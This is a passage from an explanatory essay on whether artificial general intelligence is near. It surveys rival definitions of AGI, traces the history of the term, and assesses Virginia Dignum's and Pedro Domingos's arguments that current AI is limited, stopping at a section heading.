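# Is Artificial General Intelligence Near? Deflationary and Substantialist Views of Current AI and Their Ethical Consequences

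## What the two positions claim, and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but there is no generally accepted exact definition. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, aim to build it. Researchers, philosophers and executives disagree about whether AGI is near or already here, and some doubt that the term is clear enough for the question to have an answer.

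People who hold deflationary views regard current AI as a limited tool, and AGI as a poor concept, a distant prospect, or both. Those who hold substantialist views think AGI names a real level of ability that AI systems have reached or will probably reach within about a decade. Some of the confusion between the two sides comes from older terms that don't distinguish what a machine can do from whether it has a mind.

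### Minds and abilities

The labels "weak AI" and "strong AI" go back to *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), by the Berkeley philosopher John Searle. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test psychological hypotheses more exactly. "Strong AI" was the view that a computer running the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them too. Applied to programs, the distinction is between only simulating a mind and having one, regardless of how capable the program is. Searle had no objection to weak AI and wrote the article to argue against strong AI.

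Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could give answers of that sort. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in stories and questions, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Even if the rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still understands no Chinese, and he argued that a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks. Some defenders of strong AI replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook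 and scratch paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese. Most philosophers who have since written about the argument have tried to refute it.

Searle stipulates that the program performs perfectly and then denies that it understands. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't show any limit on what programs can do, so anyone who wants to show that present systems fall short of general ability needs different evidence. Likewise, a system could pass every test of ability anyone has devised without settling whether it is conscious. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a fully general system could exist without consciousness, and someone who thinks a mind just is a certain organisation of functions may well doubt it. But the common definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and none of those set out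 below requires consciousness.

"Weak" later changed its meaning. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and contrasted it with "narrow AI", a system that can do only one task or a small set of tasks. Once "strong" meant general, "weak" came to mean narrow, as it commonly does today. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, objected in his post *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "weak" insulted the people who built such systems, since Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, was a rather strong chess player. He also called strong AI "John Searle's hypothesis", although Searle had set out to refute it.

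Generality is also distinct from level of ability. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in virtually every cognitive field, which is a much higher bar than AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a system is conscious.

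Deep Blue took in a chess position and put out a move. Its designers built in the rules of chess and a way of scoring positions, and it searched ahead through a great many continuations. It could only play chess. A large language model (LLM), the basis of the systems people argue about now, takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. It is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run huge quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Usually they then train it further to follow instructions, to reason through problems in steps and to act. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and today it usually has an LLM at its centre. Software around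 the model, called the harness, feeds it the task. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file, and the harness performs the action and feeds back the result. This repeats until the task is finished or abandoned. The harness also keeps the notes that serve as memory.

Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of whatever the text is about, even though the task is nominally as narrow as playing chess. Users can therefore ask for an open-ended range of things. An agent can also run a chess program and use its moves, so anyone judging "the system" has to decide whether that means the model alone or the model with its harness and tools.

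### Where the term came from

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons, Mark Gubrud (1997) used "artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be "conscious".

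Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, because no real system is ever totally general and nobody has a wholly clear idea of what "intelligence" means, but he used it anyway. The book came out in 2005 by his account, although scholars usually cite it as 2007, and he learned about Gubrud only some years later.

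The early users of the term meant different things by it. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for Goertzel's book, described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", whereas Gubrud had been thinking about what a machine could replace. Two of the three main definitions in use today differ in the same way.

### Three definitions and one imagined system

OpenAI took up the idea of replacement in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the test is how much paid work the systems can do better than the people who now do it.

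Other definitions compare machines directly with human cognition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists this remark among several definitions it rejects. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they split it into ten abilities taken from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. They specify that this measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward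 AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties, but they propose reporting a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

The best-known statement of the definition by learning is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what its designers built in, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. He treats skill as the output of intelligence, so if two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and become equally good at something, the one that needed less practice is the more intelligent. Chollet is defining intelligence rather than AGI, and he does not claim to have found the "one true" definition. A definition of AGI would also need a threshold, and the natural candidate is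 a system that learns unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do.

Suppose a company built a hypothetical system called the Clerk. It trained the Clerk on the recorded working days of millions of people, with thousands of worked examples of every kind of contract, diagnosis, invoice and computer program, and connected it to robots for manual work. The Clerk works unsupervised and outperforms people at most paid work, but it has only the skills its training gave it. It needs ten thousand rounds of a newly invented card game to play as well as a child does after five, and it loses that skill by the next day.

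The Clerk is AGI by OpenAI's definition. It is not AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because a zero for long-term memory storage limits its score to 90% even if everything else is perfect, and the card game suggests that it would also lose points for reasoning about new problems. It does very badly by a Chollet-style standard, since nearly all its skill comes from a huge amount of practice. Without the robots, it is unclear whether the Clerk meets even OpenAI's definition, because the charter leaves open whether "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical skills out of their definition.

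The Clerk may be unrealistic. Jobs change all the time, so a machine that could not learn on the job would soon lose most of them, and the definitions would agree in practice. This is a fair reason not to obsess over the wording. Still, the company could keep the Clerk employed for years by retraining it every month on fresh recordings, without its ever learning anything efficiently. Whether the definitions converge depends on whether that kind of retraining stays affordable, which cannot be determined from the meaning of the word.

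Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that rival measures of AGI are three different quantities, not "three estimates of one quantity". Even a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval, so every definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's definition ranks paid work above unpaid work, for example, and a definition that leaves out the body ranks the mental above the physical. If they are right, more test results alone will not produce agreement on a definition, although they can still show whether a system meets a particular one.

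### Three claims

"Is AGI near?" bundles together three claims that people can accept or reject more or less separately.

The concept claim is about whether "AGI" names anything definite. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a critic who denies this outright, calling intelligence "a meaningless concept in and of itself". A milder view is that some systems are more general than others, but no threshold of generality deserves a name. The status claim is about whether present systems have general intelligence. The forecast claim is about when, if ever, AGI will exist.

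Views on whether AGI is a useful concept, whether it already exists and when it will arrive constrain one another a little. Someone who says that AGI is already here can only forecast what comes after it. Someone who rejects the concept cannot consistently give it a date, but the forecast can usually be put without the term, so they still owe an answer to questions such as when machines will do most paid work more cheaply than people. Agreeing on the concept does not commit anyone to a date. *A Definition of AGI* lists among its authors both Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, and Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

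Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden who works on responsible AI, and Pedro Domingos is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote *The AI Con*, an attack on the industry's claims. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology". The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues hold that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. The laboratory leaders include Hassabis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Musser reports that OpenAI stated in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent.

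| | Concept: does "AGI" name anything definite? | Status: do present systems have general intelligence? | Forecast: when will AGI exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignum | No, it mistakes what intelligence is | No | Rejects the goal, so gives no date |
| Domingos | Yes | No | Not before a missing discovery |
| Bender and Hanna | No | No | Reject the question |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not a useful milestone | Little hangs on the answer | No decisive date; effects spread over decades |
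| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Already here |
| Laboratory leaders | Yes, by differing definitions | Divided; OpenAI: perhaps | Now or within years |

A table this small simplifies every position in it, but it does show that Domingos is closer to Hassabis than to Dignum on the concept of AGI. All three might still give a similar answer if asked whether today's chatbots are AGI. The laboratory leaders are also less consistent about the concept than their row suggests. Aguilera Briones points out that Altman has publicly questioned whether the term is useful while his company raises money on the promise of AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone without defining AGI.

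"Deflationary" and "substantialist" are shorthand, and few of these authors apply either word to themselves. "Deflationary" also has other uses in the literature. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use it for purely operational definitions, which are meant only to give researchers a common yardstick and make no claim about what intelligence really is. Their chief example is *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind that grades systems by performance and breadth. They compare it to a cautious way of treating *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. A researcher can report *g* as a summary of the scores without believing that it corresponds to anything in the head. In this sense of the word, a laboratory that expects AGI within a few years can hold a deflationary view of it, although Blili-Hamelin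 and colleagues doubt that such yardsticks stay neutral for long, since somebody has to choose what they measure. Aguilera Briones uses "deflationary" in almost the opposite sense, for the refusal to fix any definition at all, which is much closer to Bender and Hanna's position than to DeepMind's.

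## Virginia Dignum's argument that AGI mistakes what intelligence is

Virginia Dignum has worked in AI since the late 1980s and has advised the European Commission and the United Nations on it. In her often-cited textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she wrote that the book was about the present and did not focus on superintelligence. She addresses AGI and superintelligence in *The AI Paradox* (2026), which has a chapter on each of eight "paradoxes". The first is that the more AI can do, the more clearly it shows what is irreplaceable in human intelligence.

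*What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, Tarnoff's (2026) review of the book for *The Nation*, places Dignum in a humanist tradition nearly as old as the field, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that human skill depends on having a body and being familiar with a situation, and that programmers could not capture it in explicit rules. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. He came to think that people should not hand some decisions to a computer even if it could make them well. Dignum resembles both men in that she makes claims about what machines lack and about what people should not delegate to them. Her claims about delegation do not always depend on her claims about what machines lack.

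### Made by people

Dignum's most frequent argument starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. People decide to build them, choose the data, set the purpose and put them to use, and they could choose differently at each step or not build the systems at all. An artefact cannot be a responsible agent. She concludes that the course AI takes is not inevitable and that people have to answer for what the systems do. In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, she contrasted AI with the weather, where the most anyone can do is decide whether to take an umbrella to the beach.

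So far the argument is sound. But in the book she goes further, in a sentence Tarnoff quotes: "Since we build it, we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices." Building something does not mean that we control it. People also make laws, financial markets and new breeds of dog, and often fail to foresee what these will do.

Tarnoff presses this point about LLMs in particular. An engineer can open up a car or an aeroplane and trace what each part does. The developers of an LLM know how they trained it, but the training set the billions of numbers inside, and nobody can say precisely why the model gave one answer and not another. (Tarnoff adds that cars and aeroplanes are deterministic, which matters less. A developer can largely remove the randomness from an LLM by having it always pick the likeliest next word, and it will be no easier to understand.)

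In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a keynote lecture with the same title as the textbook, Dignum (2022) described AI systems as "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users", and two sentences later complained that the pursuit of performance had produced "opaque black boxes". Both can be true only if "control" means the power to decide whether and where to use a system, or to switch it off, rather than knowledge of what it will do. In the textbook, Dignum more carefully grants that designers and deployers cannot always anticipate a system's behaviour, but concludes that chains of responsibility must still link that behaviour to people. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody foresaw.

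This version survives Tarnoff's objection, but it leaves open which people are responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, shares Dignum's assumption that only humans can be responsible agents, and still finds responsibility hard to assign. Traditionally, people are responsible for something only if they had some control over it and knew what they were doing, and when a system is opaque, it is doubtful that they knew. Responsibility is also hard to assign because of the "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them is clearly responsible for it. Dignum's textbook lists who might be responsible for a refused mortgage or a parole decision: the developer, the data provider, the maker of the sensors, the legislator who authorised the system, and the user who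 accepted its output. She says that dividing responsibility among them is not simple.

The word "we" is also ambiguous in the claim about inevitability. In *On Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, Dignum (2026) argues that few governments have the expertise or the money to take on the large technology companies, that even fewer have the will, and that they fear falling behind in the race. In the Carnegie Council interview, she said that in most cases a very small group of people makes the choices. If so, the future of AI does depend on human choices, but most of the people affected have little say in them. She would answer that this is what she wants to change, and that people who believe AI is like the weather won't try to change it.

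None of this bears on whether AGI is possible, since an AGI would be an artefact too. Someone at OpenAI could accept that people build AI, could stop building it, and must answer for the results, and still expect to build AGI in two years. Dignum needs other arguments to show that AGI is a mistaken goal.

### Patterns without comprehension

According to *The AI Paradox*, LLMs "merely simulate patterns extracted from their training data" and do not think or know anything. Simulating patterns is not comprehension. If general intelligence requires comprehension, as Dignum assumes, then LLMs do not have general intelligence, and making them bigger will not change that.

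She held much the same view before ChatGPT. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) wrote that a system can correctly identify cats in videos or cancer cells in scans without knowing what either is. In slides from 2025, she added that such systems work by correlation rather than causal mechanisms, that they cannot tell the possible from the impossible, and that skill with language is not a proxy for intelligence. In her account, LLMs have the same basic limitation as earlier systems.

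Developers train an LLM to predict text, but this doesn't show that it "merely" predicts text, because the training may have produced computations inside the network that deserve to be called reasoning. In *Going Whole Hog*, a philosophical defence of AI cognition, Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticise the "just an X" sceptic, who denies that an LLM has a mind because it is just a program of a certain kind. Anyone could say with equal accuracy that a brain is just cells exchanging chemicals and electrical pulses. Cappelen and Dever also argue for the much stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, but their objection to "just" holds even for readers who don't accept that conclusion.

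Tarnoff objects that Dignum treats a question as settled when the field is divided on it. Some disagreements are empirical, about what a model is doing at a given moment, and others are about what words like "reasoning" and "comprehension" mean. He rejects the suggestion that the whole dispute is between truth-tellers and OpenAI's marketing department. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds a similar spread of opinion about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some people believe LLMs have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, others believe they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

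Dignum could reply that a question can have a right answer even when the field is divided over it, and that she has given her answer. But "comprehension" can mean two things, and her argument has a different problem under each meaning.

It might mean an ability, such as applying a concept correctly to cases unlike those in the training data. Tests can then show whether a system has it, and the answer can change. Her 2019 slides on *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* listed common sense, understanding context and meaning, and learning from few examples among the things AI "cannot do (yet)". By 2026 she had concluded that machines will never fully replace "uniquely human traits", however advanced they become. Even if today's systems lack an ability, that doesn't justify going from "yet" to "never", so she needs another reason. The boundary is also hard to locate. By Tarnoff's account, the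 book lists "logical reasoning" among the things AI is good at and "complex reasoning" among those it struggles with.

Comprehension might instead be something inner that no performance guarantees. Dignum leans this way when she writes that the core difference between humans and AI lies in "the essence of being", since humans feel and AI calculates. This view is close to Searle's Chinese room argument, and like that argument it sets no limit on what machines can do. A machine without any inner life could still be AGI by the definitions of OpenAI or of Hendrycks and colleagues. Dignum can object that those definitions leave out what matters about intelligence, but she can't use this argument to predict that nobody will build a system that meets them.

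Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) take a position in between in *Large Language Models*. They point out that nobody observes another person's understanding. People attribute it to each other because this lets them predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it, and it might make sense to treat LLMs the same way in some circumstances. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* uses a similar standard to reach a conclusion Dignum would like. It accepts that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but argues that current systems do not behave like someone who knows the law in ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth. This is a better version of Dignum's argument because someone could test it by watching a model do legal work.

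Dignum told the Carnegie Council that a workable definition of AI is whatever AI cannot do yet, since chess, spam filters and satellite navigation all counted as AI until they worked. The idea of human intelligence can shift in the same way. If each ability stops counting as distinctively human once a machine acquires it, whatever is left will always look irreplaceable, and her first paradox would hold even in a world full of AGI. Dignum avoids this problem when she commits herself to particular traits, such as creativity, empathy and moral discernment, but then she has to defend the claim for each one.

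### Superintelligence as human cooperation

The "superintelligence paradox" is the heart of her case against the concept of AGI, and it sums up her claim that the pursuit of AGI leads people to discover that true superintelligence lies in human cooperation. The argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence developed on a foundation of cooperation, communication and group living.
2. So intelligence is a collective achievement and never emerges purely in isolation.
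3. AGI is the project of building one machine that can do everything by itself.
4. So the project rests on a mistake about what intelligence is.

In the interview she went further and argued that AGI already exists, if the term means a system more intelligent than any one of us. She reasoned that two people working together are more intelligent than either alone, and a society that works well is more intelligent still, so "we altogether are AGI".

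These ideas go back to *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, where she objected that AI researchers treat a system as a lone reasoner pursuing its own ends. She drew alternatives from feminist theory and from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity is rooted in connections with others. She also objected to picturing intelligence as a ladder that machines climb, noting that biologists and anthropologists replaced ladders with branching trees long ago. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, shares her bolder conclusion. He argues in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems.

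The first step is plausible, but it is about how people became intelligent, and a machine might become intelligent in another way. Even if intelligence must have a social origin, LLMs have one of a sort, because their developers trained them on what millions of people wrote, often to one another. Tarnoff calls them a composite of human culture. The third step describes the ambitions of some companies better than the concept of AGI. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "highly autonomous systems", and none of the main definitions requires an AGI to be a single machine or to work alone.

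The shorter argument redefines AGI without answering the original question. "More intelligent than any one of us" is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, and it is a weak standard even for that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already included groups in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from him, a collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects and performs vastly better than "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. If human society is a cognitive system, as Dignum's argument requires, then it doesn't meet this definition, because it is a current system and can't vastly outperform itself. More importantly, telling a translator that humanity is already superintelligent doesn't help her judge whether a machine will soon do her job for less money.

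Dignum does have a good point about what to compare machines with. A system that equals a good aeronautical engineer does not equal an aircraft manufacturer, and people who infer that a machine as clever as a person could replace us all overlook the role of organisations. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* draws on the software engineer Ramez Naam to make a related argument about the speed of change. A vast collection of existing tools produces each new tool, which then usually joins the collection. On this view, an AI cleverer than any human would be one more contributor to a large network, and its arrival would bring smaller and more gradual changes than people expect when they imagine a single mind rewriting itself.

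An obvious reply draws on a point in Dignum's own textbook, that software "can be copied and does not need to be paid". A company with one machine as good as an engineer could soon have ten thousand of them working together. Whether they would cooperate as well as people do is an open empirical question, and the importance of cooperation to human intelligence does not settle it.

### Aeroplanes and eggs

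Dignum also thinks the expectation of AGI is absurd on its face. In *The AI Paradox* she compares it to expecting aeroplanes to start laying eggs because engineers keep improving how they fly. Her argument is that better flying brings an aeroplane no nearer to laying eggs, because laying eggs is part of a bird's life and has no role in flight. Likewise, the full range of human intelligence belongs to a living being, so better AI brings a "nonliving, mechanical artifact" no nearer to it.

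The argument depends on its second premise. Birds fly and lay eggs, but engineers reproduced only the flying, by different means, and aircraft eventually surpassed birds in speed and range. People who expect AGI think that reasoning, planning and learning are like flight, functions that a machine can perform in its own way, whereas Dignum thinks they are like laying eggs. The comparison illustrates her view vividly but gives no reason to hold it, and someone who disagrees could use the same example to argue the opposite. The cases also differ because no aircraft manufacturer is trying to produce eggs, while several of the largest AI companies spend heavily on making their systems more general.

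The analogy works better as a warning against expecting machines to become like people in every respect. Bryson (2018), in *Living with AGI*, rejects the assumption that machines grow more humanlike as they grow more intelligent. In her view, no machine will share human motives and perceptions as much as chimpanzees, dogs or even fish do. But Bryson separates humanlikeness from intelligence, while Dignum's analogy conflates them. Feelings, bodies and a stake in staying alive may well be comparable to laying eggs, but proving theorems and running a warehouse look more like flying.

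Kirkus Reviews' *The AI Paradox* reports that Dignum disputes warnings of catastrophe from researchers such as Yoshua Bengio because AI systems lack humanlike motives, and says people should worry more about those who develop, own and deploy the systems. Her concern about these people is reasonable whatever one thinks of AGI. Her argument about motives is weaker, since a machine can cause harm without having any, as when an aeroplane crashes.

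Her own account of the field's history also counts against calling the expectation absurd. In *Looking Further*, the last chapter of the textbook, Dignum (2019) recalled that people had overestimated AI several times and underestimated it "at least as many times". She had spent most of her career justifying research that others thought would probably never yield a useful product.

### Frankenstein's monster

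In the book, Dignum calls LLMs "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster", meaning that they stitch together fragments of human language without understanding or intention. Tarnoff points out that the monster in Mary Shelley's novel thinks, feels, schemes, teaches himself to read and loves *Paradise Lost*. He uses the comparison differently, suggesting that an LLM is man-made yet alien and "semi-obedient at best", though he warns readers not to conclude that it is sentient. If LLMs are like that, he thinks it is unwise to regulate them like cars, with the aim of helping the industry put them everywhere safely. He would restrict AI to certain spheres and functions.

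Her writings already contain part of an answer. She could say that opacity results from a choice. She told the Carnegie Council that researchers can also build AI from rules, plans and causal relations, and that such systems are much more transparent and easier to govern, though they have problems of their own. For systems that remain opaque, she and Andrea Aler Tubella developed what they call the Glass Box approach, in which people state the values a system must respect, turn them into concrete requirements, and check its inputs and outputs against them without having to see inside the model. But choosing a more transparent system can mean accepting lower accuracy. In her 2019 slides, Dignum asks whether one should prefer a system that is 95% accurate and gives no explanation or one that is 80% accurate and does. For open-ended work with language, the gap in performance is much wider, because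 nobody has built a rule-based system that comes near an LLM.

She would also dislike the word "alien". In her essay on the encyclical, she argues that the real danger is designing institutions as if machines were persons, because this takes responsibility away from creators, operators and regulators and replaces it with a vague anxiety about the technology. But Tarnoff still holds the companies responsible, and both he and Dignum want limits on what they may do with their product. They differ mainly on whether "tool" is a safe word for something whose behaviour its makers can't fully predict. Tarnoff has the better case here, because calling something a tool implies that its user can control what it does.

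### What she would build, and the question before that

Dignum is optimistic about AI as a complement to human intelligence, much like a calculator. Instead of a few huge general models, she favours a mix of smaller, more specialised ones that workers can use in ways that respect their autonomy and expertise. Smaller models would also weaken the largest companies, whose power comes partly from being the only ones with enough computing infrastructure to train and run large models. She wants AI to help people coordinate, because she thinks problems such as climate change and inequality persist for lack of governance and collective will. In her own summary of *The AI Paradox*, she writes that they "are not problems of insufficient intelligence". In Gustafsson's *Hello there! Virginia Dignum*, an interview aimed at small businesses, she urges small firms and developers to take responsibility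 for building ethical systems themselves.

Tarnoff doubts that the industry will go along, because investors can recover their money only if AI replaces a great deal of paid labour. Brian Clegg, in his review of *The AI Paradox*, finds the book far stronger on the issues than on solutions, which he says rely on international bodies that seem incapable of much action. If a large general model does a specialist's task better than a small specialised one, Dignum would also have to argue that autonomy and a wider spread of power justify choosing the weaker model. That argument is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on her claims about comprehension and cooperation.

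Dignum argues that "question zero" comes before any choice between large and small models: whether people should develop a given system at all, who should do it, how fast, and with what democratic mandate. She faults the encyclical for skipping this question, and holds that moratoriums and prohibitions in specific domains are legitimate answers to it. At the scale of a single office or hospital, question zero means asking, as Weizenbaum might have, what AI is for, whether this kind of problem benefits from it, and why anyone wants the extra speed.

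Question zero is the most durable part of her position, and a person who thinks AGI is three years away has more reason to ask it than she does. But judging whether AI suits a task requires an accurate idea of what AI can do. In her 2022 lecture, Dignum called for a public account of AI that minimises "both overselling and underselling", and confidently saying that AGI will never arrive risks underselling AI.

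## Pedro Domingos's argument that today's systems are too limited and a discovery is missing

Pedro Domingos also regards current AI as a limited tool, but he wants machines to become far more intelligent and thinks they can. Since his doctorate he has tried to merge the rival approaches to machine learning into one. His bestseller *The Master Algorithm* (2015) is about the search for a single learning algorithm that could discover any knowledge from data. In *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 podcast from the American technology think tank ITIF, he argued that if the world is material, as most scientists believe, a program could in principle do whatever the brain does. He therefore accepts that AGI is possible, but he denies that present systems have it and thinks nobody yet knows how to build it.

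### Computers that are too stupid

UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Domingos telling his university's student newspaper in 2015 that the problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not that they might get too smart and take it over. By "taken over" he meant that computers already make many decisions for people. Algorithms find them jobs and dates and manage their investments. These programs make mistakes that no person would make, because they do not understand what they are deciding. One of his examples is a self-driving car that mistakes someone crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag. According to Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, he concluded that people would be better off if the computers that decide for them were more intelligent.

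Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan because she has moved house four times in three years. A human loan officer would have noticed that she moved because she is a soldier. A program with more understanding would have caught this too, so Domingos is right that better AI can fix mistakes of this kind, though the bank could also give the decision back to the loan officer. But if the bank wants to find customers who will accept a bad deal, a more capable program will find more of them. Domingos would call that misuse and blame the bank.

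### Five schools and one algorithm

Domingos divides machine learning into five schools, or "tribes". The slides for his talk *Machine Learning and Intelligence* list each tribe's origin, the problem it solves and its main method.

| School | Origin | Problem | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Logic and philosophy | Combining pieces of knowledge | Inverse deduction |
| Connectionists | Neuroscience | Finding which parts of a network caused an error | Backpropagation |
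| Evolutionaries | Evolutionary biology | Discovering structure | Genetic programming |
| Bayesians | Statistics | Uncertainty | Probabilistic inference |
| Analogizers | Psychology | Judging similarity | Kernel machines |

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home. A symbolist program looks for rules that would explain the records, such as "patients over 80 who live alone come back". It works like deduction in reverse. Given "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is mortal", it would look for the rule that links them, "humans are mortal". A connectionist trains a neural network. After each wrong prediction, backpropagation works out how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the error and changes them all slightly. An evolutionary method starts with many random candidate programs, keeps those that predict best, mixes and mutates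 them, and repeats.

A Bayesian starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. If 10% of patients return, and missed appointments are twice as common among those who do, the odds that a patient who missed one will return rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. An analogizer finds the past patients most similar to this one and predicts the outcome they had.

Domingos described the weaknesses of five machine learning methods in a 2018 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was good at vision and speech but not at common sense and reasoning, and symbolic learning was the reverse. Analogical methods could learn from a few cases but worked poorly if each case came with too much information. Bayesian methods needed a great deal of computation for large amounts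 of data, and evolution was slow. A general intelligence would have to do well at all of these things, so Domingos wants one algorithm that solves all five problems. He compares the task to one that physicists still face, reconciling quantum mechanics, which works for the very small, with general relativity, which works for the very large.

His slides sketch a recipe in which weighted logical rules would represent the knowledge, genetic programming would discover the rules, backpropagation would set the weights, and probability would help to judge the result. Analogy has no obvious place in the recipe. Domingos then admits that much remains to be done and asks for ideas.

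This argument shows, at most, that general intelligence needs five abilities, not that it needs five methods. With enough data and computing power, one method might acquire all five abilities without anyone designing them in. Companies building ever larger LLMs are betting on roughly this.

### Doubts about scaling

The bet relies on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as developers add data, computing power and adjustable parameters. On a podcast with the investor Martin Casado, *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It* (2024), Domingos granted that a lot of investment is worthwhile if the laws hold and lead to human-level intelligence, but he thought that premise might well be wrong. He also predicted that AGI would not need a trillion dollars in any case, which is perhaps the safer claim. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so there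 is presumably a cheaper way.

Domingos told ITIF in 2021 that deep learning, or at least the kind then available, had a ceiling "far below AGI". In December 2025, on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pedro Domingos* (2025), he called the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, a great leap forward. But he expected people to look back and decide that 99.9% of the computing had been wasted. He complained that AI companies were spending enormous sums to get reasoning by brute force when their researchers could have spent an afternoon reading the standard textbook.

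His other complaint is that LLMs are unreliable. Eye on A.I.'s *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?* (2025) reports his view that creativity is easy and reliability is hard. An LLM can write a dozen bakery slogans in seconds, and it hardly matters if ten are bad, but a bank can't tolerate even one wrong transfer in ten thousand. Domingos told Machine Learning Street Talk that every large company needs a mode in which the program obeys the business's logic. LLMs have no such mode, he said, because they make things up even at "temperature zero", the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word. He wants a guarantee, so lower error rates would not fully satisfy him.

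### A logical rule as an equation

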